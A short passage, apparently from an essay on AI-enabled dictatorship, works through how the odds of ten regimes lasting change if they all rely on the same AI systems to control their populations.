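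The assumption that the ten regimes are independent matters too. If they all used the same AI systems to control their people, they might all last or all fall together. The chance that at least one lasts would then drop from 32% to 4%, because the regimes would no longer have ten separate chances of lasting. The expected share of humanity under a lasting dictatorship would stay at 0.8%, since if one regime lasted, all ten would, and together they rule a fifth of the world. But anyone in a free country who found a flaw in those systems could weaken all ten regimes at once.
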